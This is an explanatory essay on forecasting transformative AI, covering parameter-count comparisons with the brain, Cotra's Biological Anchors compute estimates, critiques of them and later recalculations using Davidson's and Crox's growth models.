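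Two of the trillion-parameter models that made size look impressive in 2021, Google's Switch Transformer (1.7 trillion) and GLaM (1.2 trillion), were also mixtures of experts. Hoffmann and colleagues note that such models use relatively little compute for their size. Someone who compared Switch with GPT-3 by total parameters would have thought it a tenfold advance, though much of the growth was in parameters that were not used for most tokens.

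It isn't clear whether total or active parameters should be compared with synapses. Most of the brain, like most of a mixture-of-experts model, is fairly quiet at any moment, so the total may be the better match for the brain's storage and the active count for its processing. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found that total parameters predicted factual knowledge better across mixture-of-experts models, explaining 67% of the variation in scores compared with 41% for active parameters. Mistral Large 4's total parameter count is 1% of the brain's synapse count, assuming 100 trillion synapses, and its active count is 0.05%. At one doubling a year, choosing between these figures would move a forecast date by more than four years.

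### More ability from fewer parameters

After GPT-4, the leading models became smaller. Erdil estimated in December 2024 that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Neither company had published a figure, so he based his estimates on the models' prices and speeds. He warned that the one for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two. Open-weight models gave firmer evidence because anyone can download and inspect them. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the original GPT-4 across a range of benchmarks.

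The switch to Chinchilla's rule explains only part of this. That rule minimises the cost of training, but companies also pay each time someone uses a model, and larger models cost more to run. When demand jumped after ChatGPT, companies began training small models on even more text than the rule recommends. Llama 3.1 405B had about 37 tokens per parameter. Small, fast networks became even more valuable when models began writing out long chains of reasoning before answering.

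Developers also use distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one. The small model can train on text the large one generates, or it can be trained to match the probabilities the large one assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the correct token alone. Erdil thought both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from larger models. If so, their parameter counts leave out much of the computing that produced their abilities.

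To measure ability per parameter, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, trained a series of small reference models and fitted a curve relating size to benchmark performance. They used the curve to estimate how many parameters a reference model would need to match a given model. They divided this number, the given model's effective size, by its actual size to get its capability density. Across 29 open models, the highest density doubled every 3.3 months, or about twelvefold a year. MiniCPM, released four months after Mistral 7B, matched its performance with 2.4 billion parameters instead of 7 billion.

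This rate probably overstates the gain from better methods. Xiao and colleagues calculated effective size as if every reference model had trained on one trillion tokens, so training a small model on ten trillion raises its effective size even if the methods are no better. The largest reference model had only 0.8 billion parameters, so the effective sizes of most well-known models are extrapolations. Xiao and colleagues also found that distilled and pruned models usually had a lower density than the originals, meaning that their effective size had fallen proportionally more than their actual size.

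A simpler comparison gives a similar rate but overstates the starting size. Scientific American, citing the annual AI Index, reports that the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. That is a 142-fold reduction, or a halving every three to four months. But Chinchilla scored 67.6% with 70 billion parameters in March 2022. Starting from Chinchilla, the reduction is 18-fold and the halving time is about six months. Even if the number of parameters needed for some ability halves only every six months, a requirement of 100 trillion falls to one trillion in just over three years.

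The number of parameters needed for factual recall has not fallen this way. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to the research topics of obscure computer scientists, and tested them on open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of size, but newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. He argues that reasoning is a procedure that better training can pack into fewer parameters, while an arbitrary fact, such as the year a museum opened, has to be stored in the parameters. He cites experiments that put their storage capacity at about two to four bits per parameter.

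Measured by stored knowledge, language models have needed far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. Landauer estimated that a person remembers roughly 10⁹ bits over a lifetime, which would fit into about 500 million parameters at two bits each. If the target is to know as much as a person, 100 trillion parameters is about 200,000 times too many. Landauer's total leaves out skills, however, and many synapses presumably serve movement, perception and other functions that a language model lacks.

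### Dates that were too early and too late

In 2021, parameter counts could make human-level AI look very close. VentureBeat (2021) quotes Feldman as saying that models had become 1,000 times larger in two years. At that rate, models would have grown from a trillion parameters in August 2021 to 100 trillion by the end of 2022. Anyone who took this as the date for human-level AI would have been too early, because model growth slowed sharply and the models of 2021 had trained on too little text to make good use of their parameters. The 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG, one of the largest dense models of the period, did no better than the much smaller Chinchilla on most of the common-sense tests used on both.

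Waiting for 100 trillion parameters now looks like the opposite mistake. The largest open-weight model in Li's sample, from April 2026, had 1.6 trillion, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones in September 2026. Li's estimates suggest that several closed models are larger than any open one, though his method can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Models of this size already do much expert mental work, so 2032 is clearly too late for many of the abilities people expected from a brain-sized model, though perhaps not for human-level AI in the fullest sense.

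Companies also keep improving models without enlarging them, and a forecaster who counts parameters would miss that progress. Mistral gave Large 4 three more weeks of training before releasing it for download in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that its coding and cyber-defence scores rose.

In 2024 Erdil gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation of models would have more parameters than GPT-4, because the switch to Chinchilla's rule could shrink models only once and cheaper hardware makes larger ones affordable. But he doubted that many customers would pay to use a model with 100 trillion parameters. He estimated that 2024 hardware could run a GPT-4-style model of that size at 10 to 20 tokens a second, for about $3,000 per million tokens. At 15 tokens a second, that comes to about $160 an hour.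 He expected models with one to ten trillion parameters to do better for the same money by spending longer on each problem.

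## The 2020 Biological Anchors forecast and its training-compute estimates

In July 2020 Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, based her requirement entirely on the computing needed for learning, which Moravec and Kurzweil had left out of theirs. Her draft report, usually called Biological Anchors or Bio Anchors, estimates the total FLOP needed to train a powerful enough model, and then when a project could afford them. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she said that earlier brain-based forecasts tended to put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. She thought this was too early because the forecasters had underestimated how hard it would be to find the brain's program.

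Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether there was a credible case for such AI arriving within 10 to 20 years. Cotra told Filan that if it was at least 40 years away, the foundation would have more reason to support high-school students and less reason to focus on the machine-learning researchers of the time.

The target was transformative AI, meaning software with as much impact as the agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Cotra measured this impact as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, so that an economy that doubles every 25 years would instead double every two and a half. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* puts her threshold at world output growth of about 20–30% a year. She based the factor of ten on the Industrial Revolution, telling Docker in *Ajeya Cotra on forecasting transformative artificial intelligence* that growth rose from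 roughly 0.1% a year before it to roughly 1% after.

Her example of a sufficiently capable model was a virtual worker that could do any remote job about as well, quickly and cheaply as a person. A transformative model could be somewhat weaker overall, with superhuman skills in some areas and gaps in others.

### From the brain's speed to a model's size

The brain's speed came from the 2020 study by Joseph Carlsmith, Cotra's colleague. He used several methods, and the most direct one counts signals at synapses, as Kurzweil had done. Each synapse passes on a signal somewhere between once every ten seconds and once or twice a second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal:

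10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Carlsmith also scaled up the compute used by artificial systems that do the same job as a known part of the brain, as Moravec had done with the retina, and compared how brains and computers move information. He based an upper limit on the brain's energy supply. Erasing one bit at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase no more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%.

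Critics usually object that neurons may do a great deal of computing that a count of signals misses. Markram made a similar complaint about IBM's simplified neurons. But synapses outnumber neurons by about a thousand to one, so the computing inside neurons would exceed the computing at synapses only if each neuron did over a thousand times as much as each synapse. Carlsmith examined many places where hidden computing might occur and found most of them implausible. His conclusion relies on expert opinion as well as measurement, and Cotra told Filan that people's reactions to it depend a lot on their taste for this kind of argument.

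Cotra used a central estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for a transformative model, ten times Carlsmith's figure for the brain. She divided his figure by 10 because the model would not need every human ability, then multiplied by 100 because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. The size of this penalty depends on the comparison. Eyes capture more detail than cameras and take less energy to make, while solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but cost far more to manufacture. A model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters if its ratio of FLOP/s to parameters matched that of existing networks.

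### Effective horizon length

The forecast next estimated how much experience a model of that size would need. Most of the uncertainty comes from what counts as one piece of experience. A language model gets feedback immediately after predicting a word. A program learning StarCraft, a strategy video game, may play for ten minutes before it gets the result. A student may work on a maths problem for an hour before checking the answer, and an animal may live for years before it reproduces or fails to.

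Cotra called this delay the effective horizon length. It is the amount of experience a model needs before its trainers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. She measured it in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in a second. With F for the model's FLOP per subjective second, H for the horizon and P for the number of parameters, her formula is

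training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

The last two factors give the number of lessons, and the constants came from studies of how existing models learn. For 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters the formula gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ lessons, or about two per parameter. If each lesson takes 32 subjective seconds, training needs

10¹⁶ × 32 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³² FLOP

Cotra drew each input from a wide distribution instead of multiplying central values, and her median for this case is lower, at about 10³¹.

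The brain's computing speed enters the formula twice, because a model that does more computation per second also has more parameters and therefore needs more training samples. A tenfold error in the speed changes the training-compute estimate by a factor of about 63. Training compute is also proportional to the horizon, the length of each sample, so a horizon a thousand times as long requires a thousand times as much compute. Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible.

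Cotra had a serious argument for the longest horizons. DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, whereas professional players train for a few years. An AI that transforms the economy would have to learn unfamiliar jobs or sciences much faster than AlphaStar learned StarCraft. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a fast learning method by hand, so she expected them to use the existing slow one to find a model that learns faster, which is called meta-learning. Natural selection seems to have improved animals' ability to learn over generations lasting months or years, so it might take that long to tell which of two similar models learns better.

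Trainers might also find shortcuts, such as rewarding actions they expect to help later, as adults praise children for doing homework. A model could learn short steps of reasoning and string them together, or learn a rule from small problems that also works on large ones. If training mixed short and long tasks, the model might need only a few long ones.

One of Cotra's examples shows how much the training-compute estimate depends on the mix of lesson lengths. Suppose that a share q of the lessons last one second, the same share of the remainder last ten seconds, and so on, up to a billion seconds. Raising q from 20% to 80% shortens the average lesson from 4.4 years to 15 minutes, which cuts the training compute by a factor of about 150,000. Nobody knew the right value of q, or whether lessons would follow such a pattern.

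She therefore split the range into three anchors, each covering a factor of a thousand. Short horizons run from one second to 17 minutes, medium ones from there to about 12 days, and long ones up to 32 years. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Alexander argues that METR's results rule out the short anchor. But METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks a trained model can do, and a model might learn to do long tasks by training on short ones.

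Cotra distinguished the horizon from noise in the feedback. A trainer can average out noise by running many examples at once, but has to let the model work for an hour to see the result of an hour's work. Horizons also seemed to be getting longer. Cotra told Filan that programs playing Atari games in 2015 effectively looked about seven seconds ahead, while the strategy-game programs of 2020 looked five to ten minutes ahead.

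She suggested testing the idea by training a model on a puzzle game that takes a good player an hour per level and gives no score along the way. If training took much less compute than an hour-long horizon implied, she would put far more weight on the short-horizon anchor. Nobody had studied effective horizon length directly when she gave the interview in 2021.

### Learning in one lifetime

The other three anchors borrow more directly from biology. For the cheapest, Cotra added up the brain's computing from birth to about age 32, or roughly a billion seconds:

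10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Ajeya Cotra's estimate of the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood was only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar. She multiplied it by 1,000, partly because existing models needed so much data to learn. GPT-3 had been trained on the equivalent of about 100 human lifetimes of text and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. Babies may also start with useful expectations about faces, objects and language. Learning also seemed more comparable to building something than to running it, and one brief survey found that manufactured objects cost three to five orders of magnitude more to make than their natural counterparts, but only one to three more to run.

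Even with a median of 10²⁷ FLOP, the lifetime anchor implied a good chance that some company could already have trained a transformative model for $1 billion or less. Cotra thought that if this were possible, somebody would probably have done it. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷, with smaller reductions for larger requirements. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and raised the lifetime median to 10²⁸.

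People who expected AI within about five years objected that Cotra had too much faith in markets and had nearly ruled out their view in advance. They had a point, because a company has to believe that a method will work before it spends $1 billion on it. The lack of a transformative model in 2020 was good evidence that nobody had tried a cheap method that worked, but weaker evidence that no such method existed.

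### The genome as a compact design

The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, far less than the brain it helps to build. Cotra's genome anchor assumed a model that would run at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second but have only about 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, one for each byte of the genome. A model with fewer parameters needs fewer training samples, but Cotra assumed that each sample would last between one and 32 years, because differences between genomes took that long to affect survival and reproduction. The median estimate of training compute was 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

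The genome anchor assumed a kind of network that nobody was building. It would need millions of operations per parameter at each step, while typical networks performed 1 to 100. Cotra thought that finding such a design would require either a detailed understanding of how genes build brains or an equally good, undiscovered alternative. She found it more plausible that the genome indicates how little a model has to learn from very long training tasks, with shorter tasks teaching it the rest.

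Cotra checked the genome anchor against a smaller problem, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She guessed that this would require a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with about 3 × 10⁹ parameters, and training episodes an hour long. Her usual formula put the training at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $200 million at 2020 prices, which would explain why nobody had done it. The genome method put the cost at only $2 million to $3 million. Researchers who could realistically have spent that much had tried meta-learning with little success, which she considered substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

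### Evolution as an upper limit

For the most expensive anchor, Cotra estimated all the computing in the brains of animals since the first neurons appeared, about 600 million years ago. She took a nematode, a tiny worm, as the average ancestor and assumed a population of 10²¹, each performing 10⁴ FLOP/s:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts this anchor at 10⁴⁵ FLOP, which is 10,000 times too high. Alexander also says the anchor treats all animals other than nematodes as a rounding error. But by Cotra's figures, the seven billion people now alive together perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, nearly as much as the nematodes' 10²⁵. She chose the nematode because tiny animals have probably been common throughout evolution, while large human populations are very recent. Overstating the anchor hardly affects the median date, since she gave it little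 weight and expected even 10⁴¹ FLOP to be far more than anyone could afford by 2050.

Her total counts the computation in animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. She assumed that simulating the environment would take little computing compared with running the models in it. This is reasonable for a model that learns from text, and she noted that game-playing programs used roughly as much computing as the games themselves. It is much less obvious for a simulation of evolution, where animals have to eat, move and fight.

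By a rough calculation, adding 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP per simulated second for the environment would raise her total by only 40%. Spread over the Earth's surface, that would provide about 10¹² FLOP/s for each ten-metre square, enough for a fairly detailed physical simulation. But shared among 10²¹ worms, it would provide only 4,000 FLOP/s each. Allowing each worm 10¹¹ FLOP/s instead would raise the anchor to 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

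Whether that matters depends on how much of the world a developer has to copy. A model could play simple games for a very long time, and Cotra thought natural selection was very inefficient anyway. The size of animal populations depends on how much food there is, not on how many animals an efficient search would need, and which ones survive often depends on luck. But these reductions in compute are guesses too. Better learning algorithms would not necessarily reduce the compute needed to simulate a world, so the usual allowance for algorithmic progress might not apply to that part of the estimate.

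Life on Earth may also be a misleading sample. Only beings on a planet where intelligence evolved can ask how hard it is to evolve, and it may have evolved unusually quickly on ours. If so, a typical search of this kind would need more than 10⁴¹ FLOP.

### A budget without a search procedure

Anyone using 10⁴¹ FLOP to search for a mind would also need a set of possible designs that includes one that works, a way to produce new designs and a test that favours the better ones. Evolution had all of these, but critics of the report argue that nobody knows how to specify such a set of designs and search it efficiently. If they are right, the evolution anchor does not set an upper limit on the computing AI will need.

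Cotra had already argued in the report that the money could train a network a hundred times larger than her other anchors assumed, or give a smaller one far more experience, instead of reproducing evolution. She also argued that machine learning was already much more efficient than evolution on some tasks. AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than evolution did in a second, so if the two were equally efficient, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

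This is good evidence that evolution is a wasteful way to produce particular skills, but it doesn't show that more compute would produce general ones. Cotra left a 10% chance that the compute requirement was higher than any of her anchors. She thought 25% would be defensible but could not see a case for 50%.

The objection is weaker against the short and medium anchors, because companies already had a search method in gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. The long anchor is harder to defend. Cotra sketched a training programme in which copies of a model compete and cooperate in simulated worlds for several subjective years at a time, but nobody had tried anything similar at that scale.

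Training takes time as well as money. Filan pointed out that a computer performing 10²⁰ FLOP/s would need more than 300 years to do 10³⁰ FLOP. Cotra answered that training often works well when many examples are processed at once, in few sequential steps. With 100 million examples, a developer might process 100,000 at a time and need only 1,000 steps. She was less sure that this would work for long horizons and evolution, where each lesson has to run from beginning to end, and thought this limit could push the later dates in her forecast back further.

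### How the anchors combine

Cotra gave each anchor a probability of being roughly right about the minimum compute, using the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | What sets the amount of training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Lessons of about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
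| Medium horizon | Lessons of about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Lessons of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | Not estimated | 10% |

(Epoch AI's guide gives slightly different medians and weights for the short and long horizons.)

The medians span 13 orders of magnitude, and the full distribution spans more than 20. Cotra told Filan that the anchors' weights were the most subjective part of the exercise and had drawn most of the criticism. She tried giving all six anchors equal weight, and then using only the three horizon anchors. Neither change made much difference to the chance of transformative AI within 30 years, because the low-compute and high-compute anchors roughly balance around the medium one. But equal weights did change the chance within five or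 ten years, the period Open Philanthropy cared about most.

The anchors also depend very little on the state of AI in 2020. Cotra acknowledged that somebody could have made much the same estimate around 1960, treated it as the compute requirement for that year, and expected better algorithms to reduce it by one to three orders of magnitude by 2020. She tried to avoid this problem by comparing current technology with nature, and by making her distribution wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress would hardly matter. This makes the forecast less sensitive to its starting year, but it doesn't explain why the anchor should apply to 2020.

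### Prices, spending and algorithms

Cotra used three growth rates to turn the compute requirement into a date. Epoch AI's guide says she expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude. That was half the progress of the previous 75 years, and she allowed about 80 years for it because hardware progress seemed to be slowing. She also assumed that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion. Spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the world's largest economy, a limit based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Some readers found that limit absurdly high, while others thought it would be rational to spend far more on something that could transform the economy.

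She had much less evidence about algorithms. Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They took six programs that recognise objects in photographs, released between 2012 and 2019, and trained each only until it matched AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. The newest, EfficientNet-B0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Across all six, the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months.

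Cotra assumed slower progress than this. In a passage quoted by *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she argued that large groups of researchers could work directly on a narrow task with a clear score, but not on a transformative model, because none existed to measure. Such a model might also need several separate advances, for example in vision, language and movement. An older study of six other fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months, and she settled on a halving time of two to three years.

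Cotra's argument was reasonable, but an equally reasonable one could have been made for the opposite conclusion. Matching AlexNet at image recognition was no longer difficult by 2019, and progress on an easy problem may be a poor guide to progress on a hard one. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model, and that some readers would prefer a faster rate. She also capped the total progress possible under each anchor, and told Filan that she had "basically nothing to go on" when setting those caps.

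### From 10³⁴ FLOP to 2052

Multiplied together, her growth rates make effective compute grow by about 2.4× to 2.6× a year after 2025. (This is slower than the 3.6× that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes to her forecast.) A rough version of her calculation starts with $1 billion in 2025, when she expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That pays for 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By 2050 each dollar buys about 1,000 times as much, and spending reaches its limit at roughly $500 billion. If algorithms improve at the slower of her rates, the compute needed for a given result has fallen 1,000-fold since 2020. Together these give

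4 × 10²⁶ × 1,000 × 500 × 1,000 = 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

measured by the algorithms of 2020. That is about seven times the median for medium horizons. The medium anchor and the three cheaper ones have 65% of the weight between them, but part of each distribution lies above 2 × 10³⁵, so the chance that a project can afford enough compute by 2050 comes to roughly half.

The full model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a comparison with a later forecasting tournament, gives the model's probability for 2050 as about 46%. Cotra rounded her own median to 2050. She thought the model's near-term probabilities were too high, because regulation or another obstacle might cause delays, and its long-term probabilities too low, because researchers would probably have found other routes to transformative AI by then.

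Cotra's uncertainty about the brain's computing power has a large effect on her forecast date. Carlsmith's range for it covers four orders of magnitude, which become about seven in the training formula. At a growth rate of 2.4× a year, a difference of that size moves the date by 19 years.

The adjustment to the rate of algorithmic progress also affected the forecast. In the rough calculation, a project can afford the medium-horizon median in about 2046 if the compute requirement halves every three years. If it halves every 16 months, the rate Hernandez and Brown measured, and progress has no limit, the date is about 2039. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra spent most of her time on the 2020 compute requirement and relatively little on prices, spending and algorithms.

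## Why the Biological Anchors date now looks late

Cotra's 2020 forecast gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2052. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that most forecasters now expect it sooner, with dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s. In that essay, Alexander concludes that Cotra chose a good unit but badly underestimated how fast its supply would grow. She did get the growth rate wrong, but the recalculation he relies on also cut the compute requirement 5,000-fold, so it can't show that growth was the only problem.

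### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Early critics concentrated on the requirement. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argued that no figure taken from the brain could date AI. His argument comes down to one condition. If C is the compute available, K is what people know about building minds, and f is the compute they need at each level of knowledge, AI is possible in year t if

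C(t) ≥ f(K(t))

Knowledge was much harder to quantify than compute, and Yudkowsky thought people knew almost nothing about f. The brain is one design that works with a certain amount of compute, but people might need far less if they understood minds better, or fail with any amount if they understood them too poorly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were right, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing today's minimum.

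Yudkowsky also thought AI could need less compute than a brain because biology is wasteful. He estimated that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics allows at its temperature. Critics dispute that figure. It also measures energy rather than the number of operations that thinking requires, and a brain could waste energy on every operation while performing few unnecessary ones.

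The evolution anchor was easier to criticise. *Moore's Law*, a wiki page about Alexander's blog, summarises the objection that scientists in laboratories and nematodes eating one another design things so differently that it is crazy to estimate one from the other. Defenders answered that the two are related because AI researchers have borrowed ideas from the brain. That is a reasonable defence of anchors based on the brain's size or speed, but it gives little support to one that adds up the computing done by worms over 600 million years, since nobody borrowed evolution's method of search.

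In Yudkowsky's dialogue, imaginary representatives of Open Philanthropy reply that the model already has a term for knowledge, since it assumes that the compute requirement halves every two to three years. According to the wiki's summary, they add that the forecast isn't very sensitive to this term. The model in effect replaces f(K(t)) with the 2020 requirement divided by aᵗ, where a is the yearly gain from algorithms. The remaining dispute is over whether anyone knew a, and whether knowledge grows at a steady rate at all.

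Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, answered Yudkowsky in his own name. He said the report had influenced his view of when transformative AI would arrive more than anything except his trust in other people's judgement. He thought Yudkowsky had mostly attacked assumptions the report did not make. In his view, it did not assume that developers would build AI in any particular way, and its compute estimates were not an overall forecast.

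Karnofsky was right that Cotra had distinguished the two, since she adjusted the model's probabilities by judgement and assigned a 10% probability to none of the anchors being right. But his reply doesn't settle the objection about f. If an anchor doesn't describe how anyone will build AI, there is less reason to think it gives the right amount of compute.

Yudkowsky expected AI well before the 2050s. He thought that if existing methods were going to take that long, researchers would probably discover better ones first. Alexander credits Yudkowsky for arguing that the 2050s were too late, but thinks AI has advanced by scaling up existing methods, without the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind.

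In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversations, not to events. She listed several revisions to the model, none of which was a simple increase in the rate of algorithmic progress.

### A model in which AI speeds up AI research

In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a model that allowed the growth rate to change. He started from an AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and asked how long it would take to reach 100%. "Readily" meant that the automation would be profitable for firms and that they could make the necessary changes within a year.

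Davidson's best guess was that going from 20% to 100% would require 10,000 times as much effective compute. At a steady 2.5× a year, roughly the initial growth rate in his model, that increase would take ten years. In his main scenario it took only about three and a half, because useful AI attracts more investment and does some of the research on better chips and algorithms.

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Davidson set the compute requirement the same way Cotra did, but split hardware and software research into many tasks that AI could gradually take over. Alexander reports that this moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Cotra's steady growth rates therefore left out an effect that could shift the forecast by a decade, apart from any error in the rates themselves.

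### Five years of growth data

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's growth rates with measurements by Epoch AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* applies the comparison to Cotra as well. It splits the growth in training compute into spending, computing per dollar and the length of training runs. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and computing per dollar, and they ignored the length of runs. They were far off on algorithms, which Epoch AI found to be improving 3× a year, compared with about 1.3× in the two forecasts. Compute itself grew 3.6× a year, so effective compute grew by

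3.6 (compute) × 3.0 (algorithms) ≈ 10.7× a year

Confusingly, Alexander also gives 3.6× as the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected. This fits Cotra's assumptions for the years up to 2025. She expected the cost of the largest training run to rise from about $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, which gives

2.2 (spending) × 1.3 (price) × 1.26 (algorithms) ≈ 3.6× a year

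Cotra expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025, which reduces the total to around 2.5×. Her forecast for 2025 was good. A budget of $1 billion would have bought 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at her prices, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released early that year, took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

Biological Anchors underestimated algorithmic progress largely because it relied on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which was an easy task by 2019. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on a hard task, where researchers have not yet used up the simple improvements.

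Some critics noticed the weakness early. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, guessed that algorithms were improving faster than Cotra assumed, although he had two more years of data than she did. He also objected that the whole forecast was overconfident because it used single fixed rates for hardware prices and algorithmic progress instead of ranges. The blogger nostalgebraist mainly complained that the forecast restated an assumption that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, would continue. He also mentioned briefly that the algorithm forecast relied on one paper about image classifiers, which turned out to matter much more than his main complaint.

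### Crossing twelve orders of magnitude

GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and Cotra's forecast reaches even odds at around 10³⁵, so the gap in 2020 was about twelve orders of magnitude. The time to close it is

12 / log₁₀(3.6) = 21.6 years

12 / log₁₀(10.7) = 11.7 years

The wait ends in about 2042 under the growth rates in Biological Anchors and in about 2032 under the corrected rates. Most of the ten-year difference comes from faster algorithmic progress. Raising only the rate of that progress, from 1.3× to 3×, shortens the wait to 13.1 years, while correcting only the growth in compute shortens it to 17.9 years.

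This calculation gives 2042 rather than Cotra's 2052 because it leaves out part of her forecast, mainly the slowdown she expected after 2025. Growth of 3.6× for five years and 2.5× after that gives about 2049. Her limits on spending and algorithmic progress, and the spread of her probabilities, account for the remaining three years or so. Measured against 2049, the error in growth shifts the date by about 17 years instead of ten.

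The calculation also assumes that growth of 10.7× will last. Crox thought physical compute could keep growing at its recent pace only until about 2030, when each leading company's data centres would cost nearly $1 trillion. If growth falls to 2.5× in 2030, the date moves from 2032 to 2035.

The same formula gives a separate wait for each anchor, starting from 10²³ FLOP in 2020.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Wait at 3.6× a year | Wait at 10.7× a year |
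|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 9.0 years | 4.9 years |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 14.4 years | 7.8 years |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 18.8 years | 10.2 years |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 20.6 years | 11.1 years |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 27.0 years | 14.6 years |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 32.4 years | 17.5 years |

Moving from the short horizon anchor to the long one adds 12.6 years at a growth rate of 3.6× a year, and almost seven at 10.7×. The 12.6 years is more than the ten-year difference that the two growth rates make over the whole gap. Alexander is therefore wrong to write that the differences between the horizon anchors hardly register on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

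By this estimate, the supply of effective compute reached the lifetime anchor's median in 2025, and transformative AI did not arrive. That is mild evidence against the anchor, which Cotra had given a weight of only 5%. If growth continues, supply will reach the short anchor's median in 2028 and the medium anchor's in about 2031. Transformative AI before then would suggest that her central requirement was also too high.

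### Crox also changed the requirement

According to Alexander, Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox recalculates it with Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox also worked out a new compute requirement from his estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

Crox put those systems at about 10²⁷ FLOP, counting algorithmic progress since 2022. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% automation to 100% takes about six orders of magnitude more compute, so a system already past 1% needs slightly less than that. Crox therefore estimated that full automation would require 2 × 10³² FLOP, down from 10³⁶ in Davidson's model.

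| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox's figure of 2030 is an average over several scenarios, some of which allow growth to slow down. They range from 2026 to 2035. (His starting date of 2040 is the model's main scenario, while Alexander's 2043 is a median.)

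Lowering the requirement on its own moved the date by eight years, while the faster growth moved it by five or six. Crox had modelled growth conservatively, so its effect could be somewhat larger. Even so, the recalculation does not show that Davidson's model would have given 2030 if only the growth rates had been corrected.

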